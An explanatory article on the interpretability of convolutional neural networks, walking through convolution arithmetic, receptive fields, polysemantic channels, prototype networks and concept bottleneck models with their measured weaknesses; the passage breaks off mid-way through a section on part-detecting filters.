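# Can every convolution in a neural network be made interpretable?

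## What does a convolution compute, and what would make it interpretable?

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image, or other data laid out on a grid, into an answer such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". It consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Most of the layers are convolutions, which slide a small set of numbers, called weights, over the input and take a weighted sum at each position. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's answers on labelled examples are mostly right, so a network can work well without the people who built it knowing what any particular weight is for.

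Convolutional networks are still a standard tool for medical and scientific images in 2026, although much research attention has moved to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *Convolutional neural networks for medical imaging in resource-constrained settings* (Innocent, Innocent and Innocent, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to health systems with little equipment and few specialists. The studies most often used chest X-rays for tuberculosis, pneumonia and COVID-19, while others looked at skin lesions or at malaria under the microscope. According to the review, clinicians are often reluctant to trust a "black box", a system whose reasoning they cannot inspect.

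*Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (Spielman and Zwolak, 2026) raises the same worry about networks that find solitons, narrow dips in the density of an ultracold gas, in image collections too large to sort by eye. Such a network may have memorised imaging artefacts instead of the physics, and its accuracy alone would not reveal this. The paper's alternative takes a few physically motivated measurements from each image and adds up one readable term per measurement, with the option of a few more terms for pairs of measurements. It did better than the convolutional classifiers, but it relied on physicists already knowing which measurements of a soliton matter. Where nobody knows which measurements to use, the pixels have to go through something like a convolutional network, so it is worth asking how much of that network a person could interpret.

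### One filter on a small image

Take a single grid of brightness values I and a 3×3 grid of weights K, the filter. The convolution produces a new grid O, whose value at row i and column j is

O(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ I(i + m, j + n) · K(m, n), with m and n running over 0, 1, 2.

A convolution lays the filter over a 3×3 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness underneath it, and adds up the nine products. Mathematicians call this cross-correlation and reserve "convolution" for a version with the filter flipped, but the two are interchangeable when the weights are learned (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*).

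Here is an image with a bright stripe on a dark ground, together with a filter for vertical edges and the result:

```
image (4 × 6)            filter (3 × 3)      output (2 × 4)

0  0  10  10  10  0      -1  0  1            30  30  0  -30
0  0  10  10  10  0      -1  0  1            30  30  0  -30
0  0  10  10  10  0      -1  0  1
0  0  10  10  10  0
```

At the top left, the filter covers the first three columns. Each row of the patch contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 10) = 10, so the three rows sum to 30. One step to the right, the patch still runs from dark to bright, and the sum is again 30. Inside the stripe, the −10 and +10 cancel. At the stripe's right edge, where brightness falls, the sum is −30. The output is smaller than the image because a 3×3 filter fits at only two heights in four rows and at only four places across six columns. Designers often pad the image with a border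 of zeros to avoid this shrinkage, or increase it by moving the filter two or more pixels at a time (the step size is called the stride).

This filter is easy to interpret. Its left column subtracts and its right column adds, so it gives a large positive number at an edge that goes from dark to bright. *Deep learning the atmospheric boundary layer height* (2020), an application to weather data, describes the output as the degree of similarity between the filter and each patch. This description is useful but loose, because doubling the brightness of a patch also doubles the "similarity".

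The reading also holds at every position, because the filter uses the same nine weights everywhere. Each output value depends on only nine inputs. According to *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), these two properties make convolutional networks translation-equivariant, meaning that when the picture moves sideways, the output moves with it. Dumoulin and Visin write a convolution as an ordinary matrix. For a 4×4 image and a 3×3 filter, the matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns, or 64 entries. Only nine entries in each row are non-zero, and every row reuses the same nine values, so a person who understands those nine numbers understands the whole matrix.

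### From one filter to a network

Real inputs have several grids. A colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue, and these parallel grids are its channels. A convolutional layer also produces several channels, and the values of one channel over all positions form a feature map. To make one output channel, as Dumoulin and Visin explain, the layer convolves each input channel with its own small grid of weights and adds the results position by position:

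O(c; i, j) = b(c) + Σ_d Σₘ Σₙ I(d; i + m, j + n) · K(c, d; m, n)

Here c numbers the output channels and d the input channels. "Filter" now means all the weights that produce one output channel, so it has one 3×3 slice per input channel. A layer with two input channels and three output channels has 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 weights. The sum over d, called channel mixing, combines different input channels at the same position. A 1×1 convolution, whose slices are single numbers, only mixes channels.

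The extra number b(c) is the bias. It acts as a threshold when combined with the step that usually follows, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative value with zero. With a bias of −5, each output row of the edge filter becomes 25, 25, −5, −35, and the ReLU turns this into 25, 25, 0, 0. Faint edges would disappear, and the stripe's right-hand border is also lost. Detecting that border would require a second filter with the signs reversed. Many networks then apply pooling, which summarises each small block of a feature map by one number. Taking the maximum over 2×2 blocks leaves just 25 and 0, from which we can tell only that there is a dark-to-bright edge somewhere in the left part of the picture.

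Because of the ReLU and the maximum, which weights matter depends on the image. Without them, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one larger linear operation, which we could write down and inspect like the matrix above. Skip connections also make it harder to trace where a value came from, because they add the input of a group of layers to its output. A value deep in the network is therefore partly computed by that group and partly carried over from earlier layers.

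Depth also widens the region of the image that can affect a single value, its receptive field. One 3×3 layer covers 3 pixels across, two cover 5 and three cover 7, while strides and pooling multiply the growth. However, the pixels in this region don't all have equal influence. In a one-dimensional strip with two layers of width-3 filters, five input pixels can reach a given output value, but the middle one reaches it by three routes, its neighbours by two each and the outermost by one each. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that with equal weights and no ReLU, this pattern approaches a bell curve as layers are added. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the receptive field grows linearly, so the curve covers a smaller share of the field as depth increases. In artificial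 networks, they measured a growth exponent of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had already measured something similar in a network trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene. For each channel, they took the images that produced its strongest responses, covered small patches of each image at about 5,000 places, and recorded where this changed the response.

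| Layer | Nominal receptive field (pixels across) | Measured (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 19 | 17.8 |
| Second pooling layer | 67 | 37.4 |
| Third convolution | 99 | 52.1 |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.0 |
| Last pooling layer | 195 | 72.0 |

By the last row, the region that matters has about a seventh of the nominal area. This makes it easier to locate the part of a picture that activated a channel. It helps much less with interpreting the weights, because a square 72 pixels across still contains more than 5,000 pixels, and five convolutions with their ReLUs lie between those pixels and the channel.

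### Where single filters stop being readable

A 3×3 filter in the first layer has 27 weights, nine per colour, and we can draw it as a tiny coloured patch. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), dates the modern study of network internals to 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found edge detectors in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in later ones.

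In deeper layers, the inputs to a filter are no longer colours. In a 3×3 layer with 256 input channels and 256 output channels, each filter has 256 × 9 = 2,304 weights, and the layer has 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824. The weights are also hard to interpret individually. If one of them is 0.4 and applies to input channel 137, knowing what it contributes requires knowing what channel 137 responds to, which depends on that channel's own filter in the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. Even then, the weight may not have a meaning independent of the other weights. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that even in a linear model, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or a weak immune system. The role of a convolution weight can likewise depend on the other 2,303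 weights in its filter.

Some networks reduce computation by splitting the convolution into two steps. The spatial step passes each of the 256 channels through its own 3×3 filter, and the mixing step then combines the channels with a 1×1 convolution. MobileNet, one of the lightweight designs in the medical review, uses this split. The spatial step has 256 × 9 = 2,304 weights and the mixing step has 256 × 256 = 65,536, about 97% of the total. Somebody who perfectly understood all 256 spatial filters, which can be drawn and look like edge detectors and blobs, would therefore have accounted for only about 3% of the weights.

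The split layer is more restricted than the full one. It has a single spatial pattern per input channel, which the mixing step can only scale up or down, whereas the full layer has 65,536 independent 3×3 slices, one for each pair of input and output channels. Both layers have the same number of pairs to explain, but the full layer has nine weights per pair and the split layer has one mixing weight. In both, the hard part is explaining why one input channel should count towards an output and another against it.

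We would at least like the channels to stand for recognisable things. They often do, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an example from Zhou and colleagues of a channel that responds strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. A channel that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. This one may be responding to rows of uprights, since table legs and columns both fit that description, but we can't tell from the pictures alone. The definition of polysemantic is weak because it relies on the viewer's judgement of which things are unrelated.

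*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives two reasons why such channels might arise. The network may encode a concept (a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "striped") in a combination of channels rather than a single one, or it may have more concepts than channels and superimpose them. Either way, channel mixing becomes harder to interpret. A positive weight on the table-and-temple channel could be there because of the tables, the temples or both.

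### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

An inherently interpretable model is designed so that its own computation explains its output. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model that has already been trained. For images, the most common kind is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. Rudin and colleagues compare it to an estate agent who says only that the price of a house comes from the roof and the backyard. An interpretable agent would show comparable houses and explain how the comparison led to the price. Some networks work in roughly this way, by comparing parts of an image with stored examples.

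They also argue that a post-hoc explanation cannot fully match what the model computes. If a simpler explanation agreed with the black box on every input, one could discard the black box and use the explanation as the model. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. This is a good argument against replacing a complicated function with a simple approximation. It has less force against an exact account of part of a network, such as a correct description of how one filter's weights produce its output, because such an account does not claim to be a simpler substitute for the whole. Lipton makes a related point. He draws much the same line between transparency and post-hoc explanation, but calls the division "not absolute" because some methods applied after training try to find out what the parameters do, and therefore how the model works.

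Lipton also sees an advantage in explaining an opaque model after the fact, because doing so sacrifices no predictive performance. Rudin and colleagues reply that interpretable models usually sacrifice none either, and that no scientific evidence supports a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That leaves open whether accuracy would suffer if every convolution had to be readable, because the networks they have in mind do not go that far. They list disentangling all of a network's neurons at once as an open problem, and note that the methods of 2021 could disentangle at most a single layer. A network labeled "inherently interpretable" can have dozens of ordinary convolutions in its encoder, the layers between the input and the first layer designed to be readable.

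*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) sorts methods by a simpler test: whether they start from a trained network ("passive") or change its architecture or training ("active"). This test is easy to apply, but it doesn't show how much of the resulting network anyone can understand.

### Three questions to ask of a network

To judge how much of a network an explanation covers, it helps to keep apart three questions:

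1. What does a channel respond to?
2. How do its weights produce that response?
3. How do the layers together produce this decision?

The edge filter detects dark-to-bright vertical edges by subtracting the left column from the right. If the whole network consists of that filter and a rule that outputs "stripe" when the pooled output exceeds 20, the filter contributes to the result by finding such an edge. In a large network, knowing what a channel detects may not tell us how it does so or how it affects the result. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) matches the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier to a total of 51 classes of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These matches partly show what the channels respond to, but they don't explain why a given channel responds to aeroplanes. *Zoom In* (2020), by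 Chris Olah and colleagues, began a programme of studying such mechanisms by reading algorithms out of the weights between neurons. Even someone who knew what a channel detects and how might not know whether it affected the classification of a particular X-ray.

Evidence for one answer is therefore easily mistaken for evidence for another. Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers to name the common theme in the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each channel. For around 60% of the channels in each layer, more than three quarters of the regions fitted the name. This is evidence only about the channels' responses, and it covers only the strongest ones, although weaker responses also feed into the next layer. A channel below the threshold is not necessarily polysemantic, because it may have no theme that anyone could name.

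Lipton distinguishes three kinds of model transparency that only partly fit the questions. Simulatability applies to the whole model and requires that a person could use the input and parameters to work through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability applies to the model's parts and requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency applies to the learning procedure, for example when one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution.

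Answering the questions about response and mechanism for every channel gives decomposability. Answering the question about the decision comes closer to simulatability but requires less, since an explanation of how the layers produced one decision need not let anyone redo the arithmetic. Nobody could redo it by hand anyway, because the layer from 256 channels to 256, applied to feature maps of 14 × 14 positions, takes about 116 million multiplications. At one per second, without sleep, a person would need more than three and a half years. Simulatability also depends on a model's size rather than its type. Lipton remarks that a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

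Algorithmic transparency, in his sense, does not correspond to any of the three questions. A fully understood training procedure could still yield unreadable weights, and handwritten filters would be readable without any training. Later papers differ in how they use the term. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) still uses it for the dynamics of training, while *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) apply it to the procedure that leads from input to output. Under the second definition, every convolutional network with public weights would seem to qualify, because the formulas above fully specify the procedure. The term would then no longer distinguish the edge filter from the 589,824 weights.

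The standard for interpretability is partly a matter of choice. Zhang and colleagues reject simulatability as a requirement. Their example is the source code of the Linux operating system, which they count as interpretable even though it is far too long for anyone to run in their head. A programmer can open it at any line, find out what the line does and follow the calls from there. By the same standard, a convolutional network would be interpretable if one could pick any channel, say correctly what it responds to and how it computes that response, and combine these answers well enough to trace a given decision back to the pixels.

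## Which parts of today's interpretable image classifiers remain opaque?

The two best-known kinds of inherently interpretable image classifier are prototype networks and concept bottleneck models. In both, a person can trace a decision from the answer back to a layer of readable scores, but not through the ordinary convolutional encoder below that layer.

Most prototype networks descend from ProtoPNet, which *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are stored vectors that a user sees as patches of training photographs. Its main test was on CUB-200-2011, a set of nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species that much of the later work on prototypes also uses.

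### From pixels to a score

The encoder consists of the convolutional layers of a standard network such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, followed by two new 1×1 convolutions. It turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid of latent vectors. Each vector represents a region of the photograph and contains D numbers, one per channel, where D is 128, 256 or 512. Nobody chose or named what these numbers measure.

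A prototype p is a vector of the same length. There are ten for every species, so 2,000 in all. The network compares p with the vector z at each position by taking the squared distance between them and converting it into a similarity:

d² = Σ_c (z_c − p_c)²

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the two vectors are identical. With ε set to 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps only each prototype's highest similarity over the 49 positions, so a marking that appears twice in the image counts only once. Each species' total is a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities, and the network predicts the species with the highest total.

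This comparison is closely related to convolution. The squared distance expands to |z|² − 2 z·p + |p|², and z·p is what a 1×1 convolution with p as its filter would compute. Chen and colleagues describe the prototype layer as a generalised convolution in which every filter must equal a patch of some training image. ProtoPNet therefore has one convolutional layer whose filters a person can look at. With ResNet-34 as the encoder, 35 ordinary convolutions on the main path come before it.

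### How a vector becomes a picture

Training has three stages. The first trains the encoder and the prototypes together while keeping the last layer's weights fixed. Its loss adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong answers. One pulls at least one position of each training image towards a prototype of its own species, and the other pushes the image's positions away from the prototypes of other species.

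The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest latent vector from any training image of the same species. Each prototype then corresponds, for the first time, to a place in a real photograph. To display that place, the software enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a rectangle around the top 5% of values.

Moving the prototypes in this way could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct answer will not change if the prototypes move only a little and the correct species leads by enough. With m prototypes per species, the lead must be at least 2m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that enters the limits on how far the prototypes may move. For ten prototypes per species, the minimum lead is between 13.9 and 16.2 points, depending on δ. The proof also assumes that a species'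 own prototypes have a weight of exactly 1 and all others have a weight of 0.

In the third stage, training changes only the last layer. The weight between a species and its own prototypes starts at 1, and the weight between a species and other species' prototypes starts at −0.5. A penalty then pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on arguments of the form "it is this species because it does not look like that one". The original network does not constrain the final weights to be positive, although Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues describe them that way in *This looks like what?* (2025, updated 2026), a survey of prototype networks. A species has 1,990 weights to other species' prototypes, so even small negative ones could add up to a reduction in its score that a user who looks only at the best matches would miss.

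### One woodpecker

Chen and colleagues show the calculation for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matches a stored head of that species with a similarity of 6.499. Multiplied by a weight of 1.180, this gives 7.669 points. The wing contributes 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 points, a third match adds 4.310, and the species' total is 32.736. For the red-cockaded woodpecker, the same photograph has a best similarity of 2.452 and a total of 16.886.

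Anyone can check these multiplications. The three matches shown supply only about half of the winning total, but the rest of the list has the same form. It's much harder to say why the head scored 6.499. With ε again at 0.0001, that score corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014, and the rival's best match to about 0.09. The rival's squared distance is therefore about 67 times as large, and the difference is spread over at least 128 unnamed channels.

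| Step | What a person can check |
|---|---|
| Encoder turns pixels into a 7 × 7 grid | The arithmetic, but not what any channel means |
| Distance and similarity to each prototype | The formula and the result, but not why two vectors are close |
| Maximum over positions | Everything: the 49 values make a small map |
| Pictures of the prototype and the matching patch | Whether they look alike to the person, but not whether the network relied on the same likeness |
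| Weights and totals | Everything |

Of the three questions from the previous section, ProtoPNet lets us answer the one about the decision, but only for the steps after the similarities are computed. It shows one example of what a prototype responds to, which is only a partial answer, and it doesn't show how the encoder's weights produce that response.

On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet's readable layers lowered accuracy only slightly, by at most 3.5 points across six encoders. With ResNet-34 as the encoder, ProtoPNet scored 79.2% and the ordinary network 82.3%. With VGG-19, ProtoPNet did better, with 78.0% against 75.1%. Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy. These figures don't measure how making the encoder readable too would affect accuracy.

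### Names in place of pictures

Unlike ProtoPNet, which uses pictures, a concept bottleneck model uses named properties. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)), where g turns the image x into scores for a fixed list of concepts and f turns those scores into a prediction. The prediction depends on the image only through the scores.

They built one such model for the 200 bird species and another for grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays. The bird model has 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and f is a single linear layer with 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights. We can put each weight into words, for example how much black wings count towards "crow". The X-ray model has ten concepts that radiologists rate, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. Here f is a small three-layer network, so even the upper part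 isn't readable weight by weight. A person can still change one of the ten scores and see what happens to the grade, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. Their example is a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact and corrects the score.

The map g from image to concepts is an ordinary trained network, ResNet-18 for the X-rays and Inception-v3 for the birds. Only its outputs have names, and the evidence that the names fit is that the outputs are usually right, with an error of about 3% on the birds. When Koh and colleagues used a linear formula to read the same concepts from an ordinary classifier, the error was 9.3%, so training on concepts does change what the encoder outputs. But g could predict "black wings" correctly from something in the picture other than the wings.

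The bird data make this worry more serious. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them, even one whose wings are hidden. An encoder could therefore score perfectly by recognising the species first and then listing its attributes, so the concepts would be derived from the prediction they are supposed to explain. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image. That finding relies on post-hoc methods, so it is more a reason for suspicion than a proof.

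### Leakage

Even if the encoder uses the right part of the image, its concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as undesired information passing through the bottleneck, and cites three earlier papers that found it.

If two species have identical attributes, a layer that receives only "yes" or "no" for each attribute can only guess between them. But if "black wings" tends to score 0.95 for one species and 0.75 for the other, a layer that receives the scores can tell them apart. A user would read both scores as "yes, black wings" and not know that the difference between them decided the answer.

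How much room there is for this depends on the training. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

- Independent: f learns from the true yes-or-no concepts, so it never sees what the shades of a score could tell it.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores.
- Joint: both learn at once, minimising the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts.

On the birds, the independent model misclassified 24.0% of photographs, the sequential model 24.3% and the joint model 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. Giving f access to the raw scores did not help by itself. The error fell when the encoder could adjust the scores to suit the answer, and the chosen λ was only 0.01. Koh and colleagues describe this as the model refining its concepts, but we would expect the same improvement from leakage. The concept error can't be used to distinguish the two,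 because it measures only whether each score falls on the correct side of the threshold. The question hardly arises on the X-rays, where the joint and sequential models had the same error, slightly lower than the standard network's.

### Does a match mean what it appears to mean?

ProtoPNet's pairs of pictures explain a decision only if they look alike to the user for roughly the same reason that their vectors are close. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether pictures can have close vectors without looking alike, and whether they can look alike without having close vectors.

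They first looked for noise that would move a prototype's best match to another part of a photograph, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, which is too little to see. In one example, a prototype of a head came to match the new bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had had for the head. They then tried the five strongest prototypes on each of 200 correctly classified photographs. They could move the match of at least one of the five on 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 as the encoder and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

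Researchers already knew that carefully designed noise can fool image classifiers. The new finding is that the explanation can become absurd while the answer stays correct. In one sense the explanation was still faithful, because the stomach had become the closest match in the latent grid. The user would be wrong to assume that closeness in the grid means resemblance in the picture.

In their other experiment, which needed no adversary, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture. A similar mixture might arise when a hospital pools images from different sources. Compression leaves artefacts that people barely notice. With ResNet-34, accuracy was 82.1% when the test photographs of the same 100 species were compressed and 46.1% when none were. The network had evidently learned to use the artefacts,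 but a user would have seen only matching patches of birds.

Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut the success rate of the noise to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell by about 20 points. Compressing random training images from all species brought accuracy on the original images back to 77.7% with ResNet-34, about two points below a ProtoPNet trained on clean images, and caused no noticeable loss with the other two encoders. This second remedy requires knowing about the artefact beforehand, and the explanations did not help reveal it.

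The rectangle drawn around a matched patch may also fail to show which pixels produced the match. It comes from enlarging a 7 × 7 map, but the receptive field of each position in that map extends well beyond its own square of the photograph. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this problem in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test bird, they took the strongest prototype, left the pixels inside its rectangle unchanged, and altered those outside to weaken the match. If the rectangle showed the location accurately, these changes should have had no effect. In one example, the similarity fell by 75%.

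Sacha and colleagues compared four designs and found that ProtoPNet was the most vulnerable to misalignment on most measures and TesNet the least. TesNet gives each species its own subspace of the latent space and measures similarity by projection instead of distance. Misalignment was also lower with VGG-16 as the encoder, probably because its receptive field is narrower. They propose a training method that passes each image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the matched region masked, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. This improved all four designs but lengthened training by about 40%. The penalty makes the encoder depend less on distant pixels, but it doesn't make the encoder's filters easier to interpret.

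### What people make of the matches

In the HIVE user study, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate explanations from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example from HIVE in which ProtoTree assigns similarities between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs that look quite different to a person. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE's method because people use rating scales differently and the rectangles shown to participants can include far more of the bird than the network responded to.

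Their own study used crowd workers to evaluate six prototype networks on three collections of photographs (birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives). They outlined the exact region of each match and asked workers to make choices instead of giving ratings. Workers saw two prototypes from different networks and picked the one that marked a relevant part of the animal or car, or answered "both" or "none". Then they did the same for pairs of a prototype and its match in a new photograph, picking the pair whose regions showed the same thing. In the last experiment, workers saw the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph, with their confidence levels and numbered classes, and guessed which class the network had chosen.

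| Network | Prototype acceptable | Prototype and match alike | Decision guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The middle column is the most damaging for prototype networks. Workers accepted fewer than half of the matches from every network, including TesNet, even though they liked nearly all of its prototypes. The acceptance rates are a little hard to interpret on their own, because there is no comparable figure for matches chosen by people, who might also disagree about what counts as the same thing.

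The scores in the last column are much better, but they come from an easier test. A worker who sees ten numbered classes with confidence levels can add up the evidence for each class without looking at the birds. ProtoPNet's 96% therefore shows that its final sum is easy to follow, which was already clear from the woodpecker example. The experiment also left out photographs on which using only the ten strongest prototypes would have changed the model's answer. That would have excluded most photographs for ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes and kept only 12% of its decisions on the birds when limited to ten prototypes.

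Davoodi and colleagues attribute the poor matches to training, which rewards the network for placing a photograph closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, whether or not a person would see a likeness. A patch of fur can therefore "match" an ear as long as everything else is further away. When they trained TesNet on the seven animal classes with only one prototype per class, it reached about 88% accuracy, although the prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched.

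### What the newer designs change

Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on prototype networks published between 2019 and 2025, 42 of them about images. They conclude that these networks are not intrinsically interpretable in practice, because nothing in the training gives the prototypes a meaning that people can understand. A user can't tell from a similarity score whether colour, shape or texture produced it, and two training runs of the same design can produce different prototypes.

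One simple improvement is to show several patches for each prototype instead of one. If the patches show a brown wing, a brown tail and a brown back, the user can guess that the prototype stands for the colour. This changes the prototype layer but not the design of the encoder. The user still has to infer what the patches have in common, much as the crowd workers in the previous section had to find a theme in the images that activated a channel most strongly.

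LucidPPN addresses the same ambiguity by separating colour from shape and texture, which makes it possible to measure how much a match depends on colour. This separation has to happen inside the encoder, because an ordinary encoder's output grid already mixes these properties. LucidPPN is the only design in this group that gives part of the encoder's output a meaning in advance. However, it leaves shape and texture mixed together, and it needs a separate pretrained network to find the parts of the bird.

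*PIP-Net* (2023) tries to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to human judgment. It gives the example of a faulty prototype that represents both the sun and a dog, which may still suit a classifier trained to use few prototypes. Before classification training, PIP-Net gives the encoder an extra round of training meant to place patches that people find similar close together. The encoder's layers are standard, but this training changes their weights. The sparse layer above them has weights constrained to be non-negative, unlike ProtoPNet's.

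When researchers applied PIP-Net to photographs of skin lesions, one of its prototypes for "benign" was a coloured patch that appeared only in pictures of benign lesions. The network had learned a shortcut with no medical meaning. This is a flaw in the classifier, but the prototypes worked fairly well, because a person could see the problem at a glance. The compression artefacts had stayed hidden because they don't appear as a recognisable part of a picture.

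The most recent design, *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, August 2026), greatly simplifies the top of the network and fixes all the prototypes before training. Each class has m separate channels, so 200 species with three channels each need 600. A 1×1 convolution after the encoder produces these channels, and a softmax across them makes their values at each position sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. The network takes each channel's maximum over all positions and scales the vector of maxima to length 1, giving z. The score for class c is −‖z − a_c‖, where a_c is a fixed vector of length 1 with equal entries for the class's own channels and zeros elsewhere. Since both vectors have length 1, the score equals −√(2 − 2 z·a_c), so the network picks the class whose channels have the largest sum in z.

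This leaves no weights to learn in the last layer and no projection onto training images. Carretero and colleagues tested the design on images of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers, and report that encoders were consistently more accurate with it than without it.

However, the fixed prototypes don't describe what the channels detect. The prototype for channel 412 is a vector with a 1 in place 412 and zeros elsewhere, so what the channel responds to depends entirely on the encoder and the 1×1 convolution, which learn together. A user sees where the channel responded most strongly, but no longer gets a stored patch to compare it with. Carretero and colleagues call this place the exact evidence for the channel's contribution. That is true of the position in the final grid, but the value there still depends on a much larger region of the photograph, as it does in ProtoPNet. Using a B-cos network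 as the encoder would be one way to trace the value further back, because its layers can be summarised exactly for a given image. With an ordinary encoder, OPAL gives the user only three numbers and three locations, and the user has to work out from the pictures what each channel detects.

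## Can every channel be made to stand for something a person can name?

OPAL, the last design in the previous section, reserves channels for each class without fixing what they detect. A more ambitious plan is to train each channel to respond to one thing a person can name, eventually in every layer. Rudin and colleagues call this disentanglement. In their example, a network recognises a bedroom because its "bed" and "lamp" channels are active, and all the information it extracts about lamps passes through the "lamp" channel.

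They express the requirement as a constraint on a concept c, a neuron, and the layer l that contains it:

Signal(c, neuron) = Signal(c, l)

For a convolutional layer, we can read "neuron" as "channel". One channel then carries all the layer's information about the concept, and no other channel carries any of it. Rudin and colleagues leave open how to measure a signal, so the constraint is more of a template than a test. Taken literally, it also permits polysemantic channels. The channel that responds to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings would satisfy the constraint for both concepts as long as no other channel carried information about either. A readable layer therefore also needs a rule against two concepts sharing a channel.

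Rudin and colleagues see two problems with making a "lamp" channel by training it as a lamp classifier, much as a concept bottleneck model does. First, the network may need to detect only a lamp's light, not its body, so forcing it to recognise whole lamps could lower its accuracy. Second, even if the channel classifies lamps perfectly, other channels can still carry information about lamps that the next layer can use.

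Doing this for all layers at once is much harder than doing it for one. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a network might need. Even with such a list, somebody would have to decide which layer each concept belongs in, because deep layers build objects out of the colours, textures and parts that earlier layers detect. A concept like "weather outside" cannot be learned well in the first few layers. Rudin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to write this hierarchy by hand for thousands of concepts, and they don't know how to automate it. In their medical example, doctors would want the shape of a joint in an early layer and bone spurs in a deeper one, but methods available in 2021 could only put both in the same layer.

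Even if every channel had a name, two further difficulties would remain. Somebody would have to choose concepts that matter for the task and set thresholds for those that vary continuously, such as a patient's age. The rule that combines the concepts into an answer would also have to be readable, and a single linear layer, which is readable, may be too simple for the task.

### One object part per filter

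In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) work without a list of concepts. They train each filter in a high layer to respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head, and let training determine which part. The training data need labels for the animals but not for their parts.

The method compares the filter's feature map, an n × n grid of non-negative values x, with a set of ideal maps called templates. There is one template for each position μ at which the part could appear, and a negative template for images that do not contain it. At a position d steps from μ, counting horizontal and vertical steps, the template's value is

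T = τ · max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

where τ is a small positive constant. The negative template has the value −τ everywhere. On a 3 × 3 map, three of the ten templates look like this, in units of τ:

```
part at the centre      part at top left       part absent

 -1   -1/3   -1          1   -1/3   -1         -1   -1   -1
-1/3    1   -1/3       -1/3   -1    -1         -1   -1   -1
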